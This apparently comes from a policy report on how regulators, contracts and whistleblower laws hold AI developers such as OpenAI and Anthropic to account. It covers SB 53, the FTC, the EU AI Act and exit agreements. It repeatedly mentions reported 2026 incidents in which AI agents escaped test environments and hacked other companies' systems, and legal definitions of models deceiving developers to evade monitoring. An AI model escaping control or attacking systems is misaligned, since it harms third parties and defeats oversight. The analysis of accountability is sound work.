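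A developer's legal form could matter more in Delaware than in any other state except California. Alabama's attorney general can ask whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer laws, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can also ask whether the foundation's directors did their duty. If her office found that they had received warnings about escaping agents and done nothing, she could go to the Court of Chancery to protect the charity's purpose. She could not do this with the directors of Google or Anthropic, because neither company is a charity.

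### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national law against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The day before, technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

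On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Curi's account. The commission plans to make senior executives testify as well. Those details come from one unnamed person. The commission also intended to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

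This inquiry is especially important for Anthropic because no attorney general supervises its trust as a charity. The commission can find out whether Anthropic misled its customers about safety, but not whether the trustees have served the trust's purpose. A PBC's public benefit purpose does not exempt it from the rules the commission enforces against other businesses.

The FTC's main statute covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so the OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, could argue that the commission has no authority over it. That argument would not help OpenAI much, because the PBC runs the business and holds most of the relevant records. The commission can usually collect penalties only from a company that has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, so a first case often ends with the company agreeing to change its conduct.

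### California's SB 53

Consumer law generally comes into play after a company has misled or harmed someone. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, instead requires developers of the most powerful models to explain in advance how they manage catastrophic risks. The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year, counting the revenue of affiliated companies. They must:

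- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

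SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. For 80 violations, the maximum would be $80 million, 200 times the $400,000 in the earlier calculation. The law separately protects some employees who report dangers.

Even so, Bonta did not cite SB 53 in the caption of his complaint, probably because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the July attack. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion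 in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report most or all of the 80 incidents.

The duty to follow a published framework may be more useful. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its framework under SB 53, each failure could carry the higher penalty and might also be an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But each developer writes its own framework and can avoid violations by promising less.

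SB 53 applies regardless of legal form. A charity that trained a large enough model would have the same duties as Google. Because the revenue test includes affiliates, OpenAI could not avoid those duties by moving its research into the foundation.

### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties but allows much larger fines. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and restrict its sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

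The duties apply to anyone who develops a model and puts it on the European market, even free of charge, so charities and ordinary companies face the same rules. The Commission can also restrict sales without first winning a lawsuit, which is a stronger threat than most American regulators can make, though the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption puts such incidents outside the Commission's authority. The Commission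 could answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent attacking another company's computers is operating in those conditions. OpenAI would probably reply that it never intended to test anything in real-world conditions.

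## Exit agreements, equity and staff protest

Regulators have mostly had to ask AI developers about their internal failures. Employees often already know about these failures and could tell a regulator, a director or a journalist without being subpoenaed. But developers can use contracts to keep employees quiet, even after they leave.

### How a contract silences a former employee

A confidentiality clause bars a former employee from revealing the company's private information. A non-disparagement clause bars them from criticizing the company, even when the criticism is based on public information. A third clause may bar them from mentioning the agreement at all. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because they are content or because a contract requires it.

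To get a departing employee to sign an exit agreement, a company needs something to offer or threaten. Many employers offer severance pay. A start-up can also threaten the employee's equity, the shares or similar interests that often make up most of their pay. Equity "vests" in stages as the employee works, and staff think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already received.

If a company offers a departing researcher $50,000 in severance for a promise not to criticise it, refusing costs her $50,000. If it instead threatens to cancel her $1 million of vested equity unless she signs within seven days, refusing could cost her $1 million, and the company pays nothing for her silence because she had already earned the equity. Even if she would probably win in court, a 20% chance of losing is an expected loss of $200,000 before legal fees, and a week is little time to find a lawyer.

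The company can put pressure on her without cancelling her equity. Employees of a private company can usually sell their equity only in tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company arranges. If it shut her out of those, she would still own $1 million on paper but might be unable to spend any of it for years. She alone would bear the financial cost of a warning that might help millions of people.

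### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's exit papers contained all of these terms. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that the agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later, a second Vox report, reprinted on the website North County Cruisers, described the documents in detail.

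An OpenAI separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". The documents of the company that held the equity also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's stake to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion".

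Most departing employees signed the exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused, and the terms became public soon afterwards. Vox also described a former employee who turned down the first version and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him he could not join future tender offers unless he signed.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023, and Kwon had signed the separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

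A chief executive may sign a long corporate document without reading every clause. Kwon's account is harder to accept, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Vox also published papers dated 29 April with similar terms. If Kwon's dates are right, the team had probably noticed the problem by then.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It released most of them from their promises not to criticise it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The exceptions were employees whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticise. On tender offers, OpenAI told Vox only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That did not rule out treating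 people differently because of what they had said or refused to sign.

The agreements may have mattered most before they became public. When the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, former employees who had signed could not safely have spoken publicly in support of the directors' complaints about his honesty, though nobody knows how many would have wanted to.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

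OpenAI released former staff from obligations in their exit agreements, but this left open whether the agreements had been legal. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, about a complaint they had recently filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

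The lawyers relied mainly on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower Network News reported that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such disclosures. The lawyers also alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the commission pays to whistleblowers.

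Earlier cases gave the complaint some support. In 2015 the commission penalised KBR, an engineering company, for a confidentiality statement that staff had to sign, although KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact people who had signed it. OpenAI's corrections in May would therefore not necessarily have protected it from a penalty. In January 2024 a J.P. Morgan company agreed to pay $18 million over similar restrictions on its clients.

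The commission replied to the whistleblowers, but it was unclear whether it had opened an investigation, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. In August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked Altman how many commission investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how often staff had asked permission to speak to federal authorities. No penalty over the agreements has become public. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes reduced enforcement by the commission and lower awards for whistleblowers, which may now make a penalty less likely.

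The complaint put pressure on OpenAI through Congress. Five senators questioned the company about its policies that summer, and Kwon pledged in reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. A penalty from the commission would have had limited value for AI safety, because the rule protects only reports about securities law. It would cover an employee who reported that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who warned a newspaper about a dangerous model.

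### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in an online forum in 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said the company had come to believe that the terms conflicted with its mission, had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, and had never tied them to vested equity.

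That difference is important because, in the earlier example, someone leaving Anthropic would have risked the $50,000 and someone leaving OpenAI the $1 million. But McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed. Another forum user replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade it. McCandlish then wrote, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic was not denying it had offered such confidential agreements, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic made these changes only after the OpenAI scandal, and disclosed the secrecy clause only when questioned.

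### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked at OpenAI or had done so, including Kokotajlo. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold developers to account while governments did not, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough. They asked companies to accept four principles:

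- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through vested equity;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

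No developer has publicly adopted all four principles. OpenAI and Anthropic largely met the first when they changed their contracts. In reply to the letter, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and the SSC, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These partly meet the second principle, but neither is an independent organisation. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth, and its current policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

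Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for focusing on legal protection instead of the dangers, and suggested that people who believed the dangers were so serious should accept the consequences of speaking out. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit agreement shows that some will. But very few people will give warnings if they must give up most of their savings to do so, and perhaps none will warn about problems that seem worrying but not catastrophic.

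### What the internal reporting policies offer

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal reporting policy. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers employees, contractors and others who provide services to the company. They can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and can go to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first.

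The policy treats misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" differently. Misconduct includes breaking a safety law or intentionally breaking a safety policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, investigate it and give an update within 30 days. OpenAI also reviews safety concerns, but it states no deadline and does not treat the review as a formal investigation. Its compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders or the SSC.

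An engineer who thinks a lawful, properly approved release is too dangerous therefore gets the weaker process. OpenAI has a reason for this, since its researchers often disagree in good faith about risk and it cannot investigate every disagreement as wrongdoing. But the people who signed "A Right to Warn" were mainly worried about dangers that broke no rule. The engineer also has no guaranteed route to the SSC, which can halt the release.

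Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, explains that reports go to the responsible scaling officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Kaplan and the president are both co-founders of Anthropic. AIWI praised the company for promising internal and external reviews of how well the system works, which no other leading developer had done.

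AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had earlier sent OpenAI, and calls it the most comprehensive policy from a leading AI developer. The policy still offers no appeal and does not show that the compliance team is independent of executives. It also gives no figures on how many people use the system or suffer retaliation, so outsiders can judge only its wording.

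The Future of Life Institute scored developers' whistleblowing policies twice in 2025, apparently out of ten. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave a benchmark score of 8.35 to ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems.

| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.54 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 |
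| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 |

In the second round, the Future of Life Institute gave Google, an ordinary for-profit company, a slightly higher score than either OpenAI or Anthropic. A public purpose in the charter evidently does not guarantee better treatment of staff who object. However, the scores predate OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's publication. AIWI also reports that Google had not published its full policy, so outsiders cannot easily check Google's score.

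Using these channels can be risky. According to figures cited by AIWI, about 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission first reported internally, and people who did so account for 95% of the retaliation cases the commission has documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. The figures probably describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, a higher risk for people who report internally makes sense, because a company can retaliate only against critics it knows about.

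### Acting together

Employees who act as a group are harder to punish and attract more attention. The nearly unanimous letter that brought Altman back in 2023 is the most successful example, but it also protected the value of the signatories' shares. Later campaigns better show what staff will do when they have less to gain.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's suit against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) reported that the proposed brief, which the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed, argued that taking control away from the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission". According to The Decoder, the former employees also said that nonprofit control had helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety. Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard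 in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of misleading staff about the exit agreements and called him a "person of low integrity".

Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide. Later that month, several former employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were more receptive. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in May, though nobody has shown how much the former employees contributed to that decision.

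Current staff have also asked their employers to turn down business. In 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged the companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter is some evidence that employees will support a principle that could cost their company money, but OpenAI still made a contract with the Pentagon.

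The largest of these campaigns began on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

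Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter. OpenAI also endorsed its aim in a company statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, so employees took little risk by signing. The demand also suited people with equity, because a slowdown that binds every developer harms each company much less than slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even Altman said developers might have to pace their work. The letter showed policymakers that many insiders took the danger seriously, but it did not test whether they would oppose their own employers.

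### What staff will say, and what they should

Employees know more about a company than any trustee, attorney general or shareholder does. They can see failed tests, internal arguments and rushed decisions that a regulator might discover years later or never, and they can tell which of the company's public assurances are misleading.

Their knowledge is useful only if they are willing to share it, and OpenAI's promise about vested equity removes only part of the financial pressure to stay silent. The researcher with $1 million of vested equity might also have had $3 million unvested if she had stayed. American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that a dismissed employee could lose such future payouts. By July 2026, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic expected to become billionaires or be worth tens of millions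 of dollars, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*.

Wealth can also make people more independent once they have sold their shares. Anthropic's public offering should help, because staff who can sell on a stock exchange no longer depend on the company's tender offers. Loyalty may be harder to overcome. Many people joined these companies because they believed their employer would handle AI more safely than its rivals, and they may fear that public criticism would only help those rivals.

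Staff should also keep some information private. A description of how an agent escaped from a test, for example, could help someone build another agent that does the same. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which would let a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Under that distinction, an employee could reveal that managers had cut a safety test short without revealing how the model works. According to Drew in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, AI companies have nevertheless cited trade secrets when lobbying against whistleblower provisions.

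The hardest disagreement is over who decides that internal processes have failed. If employees decide, anyone who loses an argument about a release could publish confidential material and claim protection under the fourth principle. A company that makes the decision itself can keep a dispute private indefinitely by saying its review is unfinished. An independent organisation that could examine the evidence in confidence would avoid both problems. The signatories asked for one in 2024, but neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's provides it.

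## Whistleblower laws that protect AI employees

Staff who report a danger without their employer's approval need legal protection, because a company can break its own promises not to retaliate. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff break no law. For example, releasing a new model may be legal even if an engineer believes it could help someone make a nerve agent. "A Right to Warn" gives this as a reason why ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough for AI staff.

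The United States has no single whistleblower law. A federal statute protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken the law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Employees of private companies depend instead on federal laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and on state laws, most of which cover only reports of illegal acts.

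### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry. An employer may not forbid employees to report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or retaliate against them for reporting it. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies even if a reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

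The state's attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. The office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyses an early version of the state's AI safety bill.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds two gaps in section 1102.5 that are especially important for AI. The section leaves out contractors, whom AI developers often hire to test models, and it covers only reports of breaches of the law.

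### Who can report what under SB 53

SB 53 partly fills the second gap. It created new duties, such as following a published safety framework. Neglecting these duties is now illegal, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. SB 53 also lets some employees report a catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken.

Only a "covered employee" has this further right. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that a court could read this broadly or narrowly. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it causes a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for that risk. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members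 who deal with catastrophic risks.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

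- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out some very large dangers. In the earlier example of a risky release, criminals might use a model to shut down part of a power grid and cause $400 billion in damage. A covered employee could not safely report that danger as a catastrophic risk because, as LawAI notes, the act does not cover cyberattacks that people direct, however large. The version of the bill that the committee analysed in April 2025 listed cyberattacks without this exclusion.

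The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so an OpenAI employee who feared a lawful military use of the company's models could not rely on this part of SB 53.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, observes that the act does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, the independent organisations that test developers' models.

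The list also fits poorly with how OpenAI and Anthropic are organised. An employee might most want to warn OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a release, or Anthropic's trustees. Neither body manages staff, so the company could argue that members of either body have no authority over the employee. Reporting to the attorney general would be safer, even though the SSC could act faster.

SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. An exit agreement like those OpenAI used until 2024 could therefore no longer stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general, though SB 53 would still let it bar her from speaking to a newspaper. The act does not mention former employees, so it is less clear whether it protects someone who first reports after leaving.

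#### The anonymous channel

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of the act. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. For reports of catastrophic risk, this is stricter than OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for dealing with safety concerns.

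At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Managers therefore cannot lawfully keep a serious warning sent through this channel from the board. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trustees should see it too. The trustees have no automatic right to the reports, though they can ask for information.

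Most of the OpenAI foundation's directors should see the reports because they also sit on the PBC's board. Kolter, who chairs the SSC, should receive them under the California memorandum.

LawAI found a weakness in the reporting channel's legal protection. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but to win a retaliation claim they must have had reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

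### What an employee can win

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees. SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a safety engineer reports a danger and three weeks later the company dismisses her, citing poor performance. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is stricter than the "more likely than not" standard used in most civil cases.

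An employee who sues over retaliation can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one restoring her job. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from coming forward. The order stays in force during an appeal, so the company cannot avoid it by prolonging the case.

The change in the burden of proof could decide cases that would otherwise rest on one person's word against another's. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her objections were unrelated to her departure and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The new burden of proof would help her only if her reports qualified for protection. Concerns about children using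 a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach of the law.

### Three people with something to report

#### A contractor who tests models

SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees. A contractor might spend six months "red-teaming" a model (attacking it to find its weaknesses) and find that it will help design a biological weapon. He would know more about the danger than almost anyone at the company, but the company could end his contract for warning the attorney general. He might persuade a court that he was really an employee because he worked full-time for one company under a long contract. LawAI considers that argument possible, but he would have to risk his income before learning whether a judge agreed.

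Staff of outside evaluators are in a similar position. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators cut protections for these organisations from the bill at the last minute. A developer can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop evaluators from taking their findings to a regulator.

#### A safety engineer who expects 40 deaths

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one with "more than 50" victims, so even 50 deaths would fall short. If a safety engineer who is clearly a covered employee thinks a model is likely to escape its developer's control and cause an accident that kills 40 people, the act doesn't protect her for reporting it as a catastrophic risk. LawAI criticises the law for implying that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report.

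The details of her estimate could change the answer. Serious injuries count towards the total, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would be enough. She might also mean that there is a 10% chance of an accident that kills 400 people, which gives an average of 40. The act's threshold applies to the harm a single incident could cause, and 400 deaths is well over it, so she could report that risk if it was foreseeable and material. But 400 deaths spread across many separate accidents might not count if no single accident killed more than 50 people.

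Few engineers could estimate casualties this precisely before anything had gone wrong. LawAI worries that the uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. The engineer's best course may be to check whether the company has broken its published safety framework, because she could report a breach without estimating how many people might die.

#### A marketer who sees a false statement

A marketer sees a draft announcement that a model passed all its tests for biological risks, but a colleague has shown her results in which it failed two. The company publishes the announcement anyway. She is almost certainly not a covered employee under SB 53, but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she can report the announcement as a violation. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reports it to the attorney general or her manager.

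She would keep that protection even if the company had an innocent explanation she didn't know about, as long as her belief was reasonable. A false claim that a chatbot was safe for teenagers would probably not breach SB 53, but it might breach California's consumer law, and section 1102.5 would also protect an employee who reported it.

The marketer therefore has clearer protection than the engineer, although the engineer is reporting a danger to people's lives.

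### A $10,000 fine

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for breaking the state's whistleblower rules. SB 53 did not raise that limit, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million for other breaches, including making false statements and failing to follow a safety framework. A developer could face a $1 million penalty for a false statement about safety but only a $10,000 fine for firing the marketer who reported it.

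Neither sum is large for these companies. A developer that earns just over $500 million a year, enough to count as "large" under the act, takes in $10,000 in about ten and a half minutes and $1 million in less than 18 hours.

LawAI replies that the threat of a private lawsuit could deter retaliation where the fine would not. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Compensating someone for a loss of that size would cost a company almost 200 times the maximum fine. The company would also have to hand over internal messages about the dismissal, which could embarrass it more than the payment.

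Luskin is less confident because SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensation for other losses or punitive damages, which whistleblower laws typically offer. The act does let employees use remedies from other laws. Luskin adds that California already allows people to sue over dismissals that violate public policy, although it is unclear whether the act's reference to other laws includes such suits. SB 53 also permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them.

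The lawsuit still deters more than the fine, at least when the employee is a senior researcher, whose losses are large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. It protects the marketer less well because she would have less to recover and less money for a long case.

### How useful is the California law?

Luskin calls SB 53 "all but unusable for whistleblowers" because of its high thresholds and vague definitions. That criticism is fair for the part on catastrophic risk, but the act also made it illegal to mislead the public about such risks or ignore a published safety framework. Every employee can now report those breaches, and LawAI regards this as the law's main success. How useful this is depends on how much each company promises in its framework.

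*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection. The April 2025 version would have let employees in any job report a critical risk, but its threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law halved that threshold but covered far fewer employees.

Ganz and Koch's more basic objection is that the act puts the heaviest burden on the wrong people. A developer that discovers a specific danger in a released model does not have to report it to the state until the danger has caused harm. An employee may report it earlier, but only by risking their career. Ganz and Koch want the state to require companies to provide more detailed risk assessments, so that fewer employees have to take that risk.

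Someone in government must also be able to act on a whistleblower's warning. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. OpenAI is a partial exception. If an employee reported a lawful but very dangerous release, the attorney general's office could ask whether the directors of OpenAI's foundation had neglected the foundation's mission.

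AIWI, which Koch founded, surveyed employees at leading AI developers, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, but the unanimity is still striking. Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

### New York and the proposed federal laws

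New York's general whistleblower law avoids most of these problems. It covers contractors as well as employees and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person is enough. The contractor and the engineer who expects 40 deaths would both have much better protection if they worked in New York.

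The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationwide. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes it as protecting current and former employees who report breaches of the law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI. Luskin adds that it covers independent contractors and sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also override agreements that force employees into arbitration.

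The bill would let staff take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker who faced retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the "substantial and specific" standard is well tested, because federal law has used it for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

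Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the government before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that agents might escape from a test and break into other companies' systems. To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reason to think that such an attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage or seriously hurt more than 50 people, unless OpenAI had also broken the law. Under the federal bill, the employee would only have needed to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific.

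The bill has support from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups endorsed it. But the Senate sent the bill to its health, education and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter recorded no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress must pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If Congress does not pass the original bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

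A different federal proposal could leave some staff worse off. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's whistleblower section covers employees and contractors only if they report a breach of federal law on AI. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects SB 53 to be among the laws most affected.

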